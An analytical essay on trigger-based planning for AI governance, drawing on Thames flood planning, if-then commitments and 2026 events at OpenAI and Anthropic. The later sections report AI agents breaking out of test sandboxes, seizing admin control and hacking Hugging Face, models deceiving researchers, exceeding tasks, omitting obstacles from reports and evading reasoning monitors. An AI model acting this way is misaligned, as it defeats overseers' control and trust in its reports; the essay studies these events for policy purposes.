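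Tim Reeder, who worked on the project, and the economist Nicola Ranger explain the method in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* The planners first asked at what water level each defence would stop being good enough. An improved version of the existing Barrier, for example, could cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres in extreme water levels. For each option, they estimated the level at which London would need it and how long it would take to build. They then worked backwards to a decision point, expressed as an observed water level with a range of uncertainty. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision comes sooner, and planners don't have to agree on a forecast first.

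The calculation is the same as for time horizons, except that for a steady rise the planner subtracts instead of dividing. If the water rises by r each year and the response takes L years, the signpost belongs at H − rL, where H is the critical level. The plan gives the current rate as about 3 millimetres a year, so a 20-year project has to start when the water is 6 centimetres below H, or 18 centimetres below if the rate trebled. Trebling the rate moves the signpost by only 12 centimetres, on a threshold measured in metres, whereas the disagreement about AI's doubling time moved a signpost from 10 hours to 49.

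The planners originally expected to choose between options around 2050 and to have the chosen one working by 2070. Until then they would maintain the existing defences and raise some walls. According to the project's appraisal, this was a cost-effective way to delay an irreversible decision. They would watch ten indicators, including sea level, and revise the plan every ten years, or sooner if an indicator changed significantly.

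The indicators have mostly been reassuring. The first review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that changes were generally in line with predictions and did not change the timing. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reports that the ten-year review put the possible sea level rise at up to 1.15 metres by 2100 under a higher climate scenario. But the sea was rising at about the rate the plan anticipated, so the review gave no reason to change the 2070 date, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

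The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* brings the decision date forward from 2050 to 2040, even though sea levels had risen much as forecast, to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction. The time set aside for planning new defences downstream of the Barrier also rose, from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The planners had underestimated how long they would take. Anyone setting a signpost for an AI law should probably expect their first estimate of L to be too short as well.

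Dutch researchers turned this way of planning into a general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013). The paper combines an approach descended from assumption-based planning, which uses signposts and triggers, with a way of mapping which actions can follow one another. It calls the conditions under which an action stops meeting its objectives a *tipping point*, and the time when that happens the action's *sell-by date*. The sell-by date depends on the scenario, so planners calculate it for many scenarios and look at the spread. A rough estimate is enough, such as "on average within 50 years, at the earliest 40 and at the latest 60".

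Haasnoot and colleagues draw the result like a metro map, on which each line is an action that ends at its tipping point, with interchanges where planners can switch to another. In their example, one cheap-looking action lasts only about five years before planners have to switch again. Another works for a century in every scenario except one. The map shows that the first action only delays the problem and that the second is risky, which a comparison of costs alone might hide. They illustrated the method with a real water-management problem in the Rhine Delta and concluded only that it was worth testing further.

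The government could draw such a map for its own strategy. Its current line is voluntary frameworks checked by outside evaluators, and hiring more evaluators might extend that line by some months. Another line is a licensing law, which takes one or two years to put in place, so the government has to start on it that long before the current line ends. On the dates above, the current line's sell-by date falls between March 2027 and April 2028, so a licensing law that was started now and took two years would arrive after even the latest of those dates.

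### Where the comparison breaks down

Sea level has a long record, and the same gauge can measure a rise of 10 centimetres or 2 metres. Reeder and Ranger consider long-term records a key to the method's success. METR's measurements go back only a few years and became unreliable at the point where the government needed them.

The reviews are also too infrequent for AI. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes monitoring every five years and updating the plan every ten. In five years, a time horizon that doubled every 207 days would grow about 450-fold. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a review every few months, and even then a horizon could double between reviews.

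Unlike the amount of water a barrier will hold back, the time horizon at which evaluators will fall behind can't be calculated. Flood planners had a milder form of this problem when they struggled to set thresholds for damage to wildlife habitats. Reeder and Ranger advise proposing a threshold and then testing it. The Thames planners did this for schemes to store floodwater, and more detailed modelling led them to drop that option. The AI equivalent would be a trial that gives evaluators a model that can do month-long tasks, or the nearest available model, and measures how far behind they fall.

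Unlike the sea, AI companies can also react to a published signpost. Some would have good reasons to stay just below it, or to release a model before a law applies. Long lead times encourage early release, as when the EU allowed an extra two years for models already on the market.

### If the change is abrupt

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same while the government responds. Suppose ministers settle on a doubling time of four months and start a 12-month response at 21 hours, three doublings before the evaluators fall behind. If AI systems then speed up AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, those three doublings take six months, and the evaluators fall behind when the government is half-way through its response. A new training method, or thieves publishing a leading model, could bring the same three doublings in a day.

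A signpost on a trend line can't help with that, so planners use the bottom row of the logic tree, where they expect no warning. Actions that work quickly after the failure can still wait, but only if somebody has prepared them. A regulator can order a company to suspend a model within days if a law already gives it the power and it knows whom to call. Without the law, it would need a year or more, so passing the law is an action to take now. The main advantage of dividing the work this way is probably that it doesn't depend on any estimate of D.

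To prepare for surprises, the Thames planners first tested their options against a deliberately pessimistic 4.2-metre rise in extreme water levels, which was more than anyone thought likely. They later lowered this worst case to 2.7 metres, which refined the plan but did not change its near-term recommendations. A decision that holds under such different worst cases is fairly safe to make early. The government could test its own first steps against a scenario in which models manage month-long tasks next quarter. Hiring evaluators and requiring companies to report incidents would pass because both would be useful whether or not the jump came, while a three-year pilot study of licensing would fail because it would finish long after the jump.

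For surprises that get past all this, Reeder and Ranger recommend measures that help in any climate, such as emergency planning, good maintenance and better flood warnings. Flood warnings save lives even though they come only hours or days ahead, too late to build a barrier. An AI regulator could prepare similarly by rehearsing a shutdown with the companies and keeping an up-to-date list of the hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on each model.

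## Deciding in advance what a signpost should trigger

The last two steps of assumption-based planning give planners shaping actions, meant to make an assumption hold or fail, and hedging actions, meant to prepare them better in case it fails. The hypothetical government already has some candidates, such as drafting its law early and building a second team of testers. It still has to decide which to take now, which to hold until a signpost appears, and who will give the order.

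### Shaping an assumption and preparing for its failure

According to Dewar and colleagues, Shell took both shaping and hedging actions when it worried that the price of oil would fall. As a shaping action, it began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it hoped to sell for more than ordinary petrol. The effect was limited, since Shell could influence the price of its own petrol but not the price of oil. As a hedge, it held back from buying other oil companies at the high prices of the late 1970s. When the oil price collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

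Planners have to know whether they want an assumption to hold before they can choose a shaping action. At the Army 21 workshop, each group had to agree on whether its imagined future would be good for the Army, which was sometimes surprisingly hard. One group imagined the United Nations policing the world and decided that it preferred that future to the present, but it struggled to find ways to bring it about because the Army controlled so little of what would have to change. The group worried about long-range weapons had an easier job. It wanted the weapons to stay effective, and the Army could fund research on protecting them from countermeasures.

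The government wants developers to keep to their thresholds, so it could buy AI only from those that do. It could also persuade other governments to impose the same requirements, so that developers that delay a release don't lose customers to competitors that release sooner. Parts of government may disagree about whether they want the frontier to stay in the hands of a few developers. The evaluators would like it to, because they would have fewer companies to cover, but the competition authority would probably prefer more companies at the frontier. Officials won't know which outcome to encourage until ministers decide.

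Hedging takes more work, because planners have to redo part of the plan as though the assumption had already failed. RAND's method is to write a *world*, a short description of a future in which it has failed, and ask people what they would do there. Dewar and colleagues say they recommend this more from experience than from logic. They found that a vivid situation made people more inventive, and that people also suggested new signposts while working out how the world could have come about. The description needs only enough detail to make the failure seem real to the participants.

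For the United Nations scenario, workshop participants redesigned the whole Army. Their design kept a combat force of three to five divisions, assigned a large reserve to domestic work and training, and had part of the full-time force maintain the reserves. They then asked which steps towards this design the Army could sensibly take immediately. Those steps were the hedges, and the rest of the redesign could wait until the scenario looked more likely.

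The government's exercise might begin in March 2028, after two developers have loosened their thresholds and released models that the old thresholds would have held back. A third developer has announced that it will do the same. The evaluators have results for only one of the models, and the promised law exists only as a sentence in the strategy. The minister has to answer questions in parliament the next day.

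The officials would probably start by asking the companies for their test results, and discover that no law entitles the government to see them. They would try to compare the old frameworks with the new ones, and find that the companies had replaced the old versions on their websites. They would ask for a bill, and learn that it would take a year. They can hedge against these problems in 2026 by securing a legal right to see test results, archiving the frameworks and finishing a draft of the bill. They can wait to choose which model to suspend until they know which models exist.

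Planners with five assumptions would have to write 31 worlds to cover every combination of failures, which is too many to manage. Dewar and colleagues advise taking the failures one at a time unless a particular combination clearly matters. Here, faster AI research would make developers more likely to drop their thresholds, so those two failures also need a world together. Adding it to the five worlds with single failures makes six, about as many as business planners have found manageable.

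A hedge can also undo a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The best way to prevent an attack is to stand still and look fierce, and backing away to get a head start is a hedge that may provoke one. They suggest that organisations sometimes prepare hedges in secret, or hold them until the shaping has clearly failed. A parliament can't pass a law in secret, and developers might read a bill as a sign that the government expects them to break their promises. They might equally keep their promises to stop the bill from coming into force. The government should consider which reaction is more likely before it announces anything.

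### When the odds justify acting

Suppose an action costs C and would avert a loss of L if the assumption is failing. A government that acts pays C whatever happens. A government that doesn't act loses L if the assumption is failing, which has probability p. On average, acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the government should act when

p > C ÷ L

People who study weather forecasts call this the *cost-loss rule*. A fruit grower, for example, can use it to work out how likely frost has to be before heating the orchard is worth the fuel.

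The government is considering two actions in case developers stop keeping to their thresholds. The first is to draft its law and pass it with the strictest duties suspended. Suppose this causes a loss of 1, in any unit, and averts a loss of 10 by saving a year of delay if developers do stop. It is then worth doing if the chance that they stop is above 10 per cent. The second is to switch the duties on later, so that developers need the evaluators' approval before releasing a frontier model. Suppose this causes a loss of 4, mainly by delaying useful products, and averts a further loss of 10 if developers stop. It is then worth doing only if the chance that they stop is above 40 per cent.

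The probabilities calculated earlier with Bayes' rule show when each action is due. Each row of the table starts from the planners' original probability of 20 per cent.

| What the planners have seen | Chance that the assumption is failing | Pass the law with duties suspended (above 10%) | Switch the duties on (above 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | Yes | No |
| A year without a loosened threshold | 11% | Barely | No |
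| A safety researcher's public resignation | 25% | Yes | No |
| A threshold loosened just before a release | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| A major release postponed to meet a threshold | 6% | No | No |

The government should therefore pass the law now, before any signpost appears, and switch on the duties only after it sees a loosened threshold.

Even a good trigger will often prompt action that turns out to be unnecessary. Of the 100 hypothetical governments in the earlier example, 24 see a loosened threshold, and the assumption is failing for only 12 of those. If all 24 switch on the duties, they spend 96 and avert losses of 120. Together they are 24 better off than if none had acted, although half of them didn't need the duties. If all 100 had switched on the duties without waiting, they would have spent 400 to avert losses of 200. A minister who doesn't explain this beforehand will appear to have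 made a mistake in half the cases where the trigger is met.

The rule is less exact than it looks. L is the loss that the action would avert, which is often much less than the harm people fear. If the approval duties prevented only half of the loss of 10, the government would need to be 80 per cent sure before switching them on. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, sets a similar test for costly safeguards, which should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including delays to beneficial uses of AI. He also subtracts the damage that people would prevent without the safeguards. For instance, if AI made fraud much easier, the first cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting it, and most of the feared losses might never happen.

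Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If L is 1,000, an action costing 4 is worth taking at a probability of 0.4 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. The harms of acting too early are easy to overlook, because they include rules that favour big companies over small ones and research that never gets done. They suggest looking first for actions that would help in many different futures. Karnofsky instead focuses on threats with a non-trivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and asks for a plausible account of how the AI system would contribute.

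The rule also compares only acting now and never acting, but the government can sometimes wait and learn more. Suppose the chance of failure is 50 per cent, and an inquiry will settle the question in a month. Acting now costs 4 for certain. If the government waits, it bears that cost only if the inquiry confirms the failure, but in that case it also bears the harm done during the month. The average cost of waiting is therefore 2 plus half of that harm, so waiting is better if the harm would be less than 4. The harm might be far greater if the models are already public.

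### Should a trigger be automatic?

Under an *if-then commitment*, a developer agrees to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay releasing or even building the model if those safeguards are missing. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it for newcomers in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

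His main example is a model that could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The condition might be that the model's advice gives a novice with a college education, $50,000 and six months more than a 10 per cent chance of success. If so, the developer could release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

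Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about AI risk could still agree in advance on the safeguards that a model with a given dangerous capability would require. Someone who expects such a model next year would expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never exist would expect to pay for little more than some testing. Neither has to persuade the other about dates. The agreement also gives evaluators a specific capability to test for and security teams a goal.

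The argument works best when the condition is strong evidence of danger. The sceptical minister thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that developers are abandoning their thresholds. A loosened threshold raises her estimate to 17 per cent, well short of the 40 per cent needed for switching on the duties, so she has no reason to agree to that condition in advance. If a developer abandoned its framework altogether, which is 50 times likelier if the assumption is failing than if it is holding, her estimate would rise to about 72 per cent and the planners' to 93, so they could all agree in advance to that condition. But a condition strong enough to convince everybody may not be met until very late.

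Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people disagree about what it means when a model reaches one, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They also point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and that no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

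That history is weaker evidence against commitments than it first appears. Governments hadn't promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam, so their inaction shows only that a milestone doesn't change policy by itself. Karnofsky could cite the same inaction as a reason to make promises. But the history supports the point about specifying thresholds. Passing professional exams sounded momentous before models did it, and a government that had committed to imposing strict controls when a model passed one would probably have acted too soon.

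The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson. It lists conditions that somebody might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that appears to deceive people, and argues that models have met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. Whether this is right depends on whether people have learned since 2020 that these behaviours are less dangerous than they sounded, or have merely got used to them. That would be easier to settle if people recorded the reason for each threshold, because they could then check whether the reason still holds.

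Automatic consequences also affect what people report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued when it rewrote its framework in February 2026 that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Reports become less reliable as the people making them have more to lose from the trigger.

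Karnofsky, one of the idea's main advocates, has moved towards its critics and now places less weight on firm promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post about that rewrite, he recalls that one goal of the original policies was to make companies hurry to develop safeguards. This didn't require unbreakable commitments, he writes, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals.

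Others still favour automatic triggers, at least for governments. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies using AI set conditions that would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, with a review of the whole arrangement every three to six months. Xavier synthesises other people's work and hasn't tested the proposal. But automatic triggers are easier to defend in this setting than in Karnofsky's, because a court that suspends its own AI system bears the consequences itself and can switch the system back on the next day.

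The two sides also agree on more than the argument about trip wires suggests. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete reassessment triggers in the same report. They want decision-makers to revise any assumption that progress will be slow if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. So they are willing to set thresholds in advance but not to fix the response. People could still argue for months about whether AI had reached one of these thresholds, but mistakes in the threshold do much less harm when a trigger leads only to a review.

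A government can use both automatic triggers and triggers that require a review. Automatic triggers suit actions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as publishing a finding or withdrawing an approval. Reviews suit expensive actions, but people can hold the review and then change nothing, as the policy institute's board could. One remedy is for the expensive measure to take effect after a set number of days unless a minister publicly gives a reason to stop it.

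### What a usable trigger specifies

A trigger needs to specify how sure people must be that it has been met and what happens if they can't tell. Karnofsky's *limit evals* offer one way to do this. They are the hardest tests of a capability that evaluators could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passes might still not be dangerous in the real world, but evaluators have no harder test left that could show it is safe. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous and act accordingly, which puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming it is safe.

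Different policies should also respond to different kinds of evidence. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses show up in statistics, provided the government has already built the programmes, which takes years.

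The trigger must also specify who decides. The decider shouldn't be anyone the response would hurt, given the incentive Anthropic described. The trigger needs a deadline, because people who dislike the response can always ask for more evidence. The response has to be specific enough that officials could carry it out the next morning.

Planners most often forget to set a condition for reversing the response. Without one, a mistaken trigger can leave an expensive measure in place for years, and people who foresee this will resist setting the trigger at all. A reversal condition ends the response when the danger has gone or turns out never to have existed. It differs from the "escape clause" that Karnofsky suggests for voluntary commitments, which lets a company stop complying, even though the danger remains, if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model.

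For the assumption that developers keep to their thresholds, the government might write:

> The trigger is a finding by the head of the evaluation office that a listed developer more likely than not loosened a capability threshold and, within 60 days, released a model that had reached the old one. If the developer won't hand over its test results, the office assumes that the model had reached the old threshold. The office publishes its finding within 14 days of the release and withdraws its approval of the model at the same time. If the developer disputes the finding, a standing panel of three people, none of whom works for the ministry or a developer, settles the matter within a further 14 days. Thirty days after publication, every listed developer needs the office's approval before releasing a frontier model, unless the panel has overturned the finding or the minister tells parliament in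 writing why the requirement should not apply. The requirement ends after 12 months unless parliament renews it. It ends sooner if the developer restores its threshold and no listed developer loosens one for six months.

The withdrawal is automatic and does the government little harm if the finding turns out to be wrong. The approval requirement costs 4, so the minister can stop it, but only in public.

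### What has to exist before the trigger

The trigger depends on several things already being in place, including a law with suspended duties, a right to see test results, and a three-member panel. *Capability-based planning*, a method from defence and homeland security, can identify such requirements. Planners consider many possible crises and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

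*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI. One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask today who would detect this, which agency would be responsible and what legal power it would have to make the cloud company shut the model down, because the answers don't depend on a forecast.

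Mengesha and colleagues want the crises to be varied because narrow preparation has failed before. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the plans for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. The researchers therefore chose three yes-or-no questions for each type of crisis, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They covered four types: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

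For each scenario, they asked whether it required a given capability, whether a competent government could improvise that capability in time, and whether anything could substitute for it. They judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities they rated. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. The shortfall was smaller for biological attacks and cyberattacks, probably because governments already have agencies for disease and computer security.

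These results come from a pilot in which the researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed, each at most twice, using their own judgement. They don't put much weight on the numbers. Their finding about coordination is more persuasive because it hardly depended on the government's aims. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule they tried. They recommend choosing a lead body for each type of crisis beforehand, which would cost very little. By the cost-loss rule, an action that costs 0.1 and averts a loss of 10 is worth taking if the chance of that loss is at least 1 per cent.

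Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so their method helps a government decide what to have ready but not when to use it. Combining their method with the cost-loss rule shows why the preparation matters. Suppose the government's response needs five things: the suspended law, access to test results, enough evaluators to handle the approvals, the panel, and a named official at each developer who can be reached by phone. If each is 90 per cent likely to work when needed, and their failures are independent, all five work only 59 per cent of the time.

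If the response achieves nothing unless all five parts work, the average loss it averts falls from 10 to 5.9. Because it still costs 4, the government should impose the duties only if the chance of failure is above 68 per cent. Crossing a loosened threshold raises that chance only to 50 per cent, so a badly prepared government would do better to ignore the trigger. If rehearsals made each part 98 per cent reliable, the required chance would fall to 44 per cent, and the trigger would again be worth acting on.

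## What AI companies did when they reached their own thresholds

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, which are the largest real trial of triggers in AI governance. In 2026, OpenAI reached a threshold that was burdensome to comply with, and Anthropic withdrew the most burdensome promise in its framework. OpenAI's case is better documented, mainly because OpenAI described its decisions as it made them, so much of the evidence is the company's own account.

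### How a framework ties a capability to a promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI lists an ability only if the company can measure it and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to repair.

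OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model reaches *High* if it makes an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. For hacking, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

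OpenAI promised that at its Critical threshold it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It hadn't written that standard when it made the promise, so the length of any halt would depend on how quickly it could write one. The decision also stays inside the company, where a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

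Tests often can't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI now tends to act when it can't rule the threshold out. It treated a version of GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical weapons, and turned on the matching safeguards, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By December 2025 the company was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025).

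Treating a model as High when test results are unclear puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe, as Karnofsky recommends for limit evals. It also gives some protection against models that hold back in tests. But it makes the label less informative, since a model that OpenAI treats as High may be dangerous or may only be hard to test. The practice is also much harder to keep up when it means halting a product's development on suspicion rather than adding safeguards.

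### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI released its first model rated High for hacking in February 2026. It later gave all three models in its GPT-5.6 family the same rating, and found that none of them had reached High for speeding up AI research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical for its next model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

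OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet a new set of security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also committed to having government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. It did not announce a halt to Astra's development, and smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls.

The formal decision came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and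 took control of a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI's evidence about the capability is quite good, because it replaced a doubtful test with a fresh one and checked it against expert judgement. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI's response matched its promise. A strict reader would say that the framework called for a halt and OpenAI only slowed down. OpenAI could answer that it specified the new controls on the day it announced the suspicion, so it had already met the condition for ending a halt. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hadn't published a Critical standard beforehand to compare the controls with.

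OpenAI also announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. When testers tried to trick the models into fulfilling forbidden hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past Astra. OpenAI therefore uses further safeguards, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, but the announcement gives no figure for how much remaining risk would be too much.

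OpenAI clearly made some sacrifices in its response. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned customers that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

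The people who make these judgements may have changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### An incident that no threshold covered

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, while OpenAI was still preparing Astra, which was not involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were trying to solve an evaluation and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

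The report also lists earlier signs of trouble:

- In May, agents began leaving one another messages in a shared system that was only supposed to supply them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet from environments that should have blocked it, and an internal team noticed at around that time.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the shared system in this way. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.
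- On 5 July, after the shared system had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

Agents found another way out the next day and got into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

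Outsiders have examined only part of this. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period starts on the day the evaluations resumed, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report for the signs from May and June.

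OpenAI had imagined such an incident. Its 2025 framework describes how a model that could get round its isolation and monitoring might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But OpenAI hadn't named an event that would show this was happening, or said what staff should do when they saw one. Its plans had no signpost for the load-bearing, vulnerable assumption that closed test environments would stay closed. The High safeguards against misuse were also little help, since OpenAI had to have them ready only before an outside release.

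### The pauses

OpenAI's response to the break-in was more drastic than its response in June. It immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and let each kind of work resume only after checking it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

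It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's response was due to the incident and how much to the threshold, because OpenAI gives both as reasons for slowing down. In its September announcement, it attributed the two-week pause to the incident. The threshold seems to explain the extra controls on Astra itself, and perhaps part of the longer hold on the largest run.

OpenAI also wrote new triggers. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is much more usable than the Critical promise in the framework because it sets a deadline, names the teams that must act and makes stopping the default. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

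A second escape followed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network setting and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account of the event. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had not paused work on that scale when agents reached the internet in May, probably because it did not yet know where such an escape could lead. OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a research run's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to training its frontier models without live internet access.

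### A release shelved because of behaviour

In late September OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

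No capability threshold required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1, because its thresholds measure what a model can do and the problem with GPT-6.1 was how it tended to behave. The decision reflects well on OpenAI, but less than it seems to, because a company might also hold back an unreliable product to avoid annoying its customers.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which rates the model Critical for hacking and High for speeding up AI research, the first OpenAI release to be rated High in that category. On most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its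 written reasoning.

OpenAI relied on this kind of monitoring, among other safeguards, to release a model at Critical, so a newer model that evades it better weakens the case that those safeguards are sufficient. Zvi, a persistent critic, expects such monitoring to lose its value soon where it matters most, although he accepts that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch some sabotage attempts. OpenAI's published framework lists the undermining of safeguards as a research subject. If OpenAI finds this ability or tendency in a model at High or Critical, it must show that its safeguards can withstand it, but the framework sets no threshold for the ability itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing, before each release, how easy a model is to monitor, and those tests would be a sensible place to set a threshold.

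### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One of its reasons was that the old version had discouraged it from admitting that it had reached a higher threshold.

Another argument against pausing alone is that a developer that stops while others continue loses ground, and a less careful developer may release the same dangerous model a few months later. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI similarly says that its pauses hurt it competitively and that it had to decide on them without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

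If the prospect of a pause tempts a company to misreport, one remedy is to remove the pause. Another is to let an outsider decide whether the company has reached the threshold, which would have preserved Anthropic's pledge to pause. The competitive argument for the rewrite is also weaker than it sounds, because everybody knew in 2023 that a pause would hurt the company that paused. The pledge was valuable because Anthropic had made it anyway, and governments and others could plan around it.

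To Anthropic's credit, it made the change openly, so outsiders could compare the two versions and object. InfoCom reports that the company has since delayed the first stage of training its new frontier models by six weeks, and that it described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but planners can't count on it doing so.

Anthropic still judges its own thresholds, so it still has an incentive to misreport. One threshold is a sustained doubling in the speed of its AI research, and Anthropic found that this had not happened. METR's autumn estimate of the speed-up was about twofold, right at that threshold.

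Anthropic could honestly have given either answer, because "sustained" might mean three months or twelve, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, but outsiders learn little when a company chooses the less expensive of two answers that the evidence allows.

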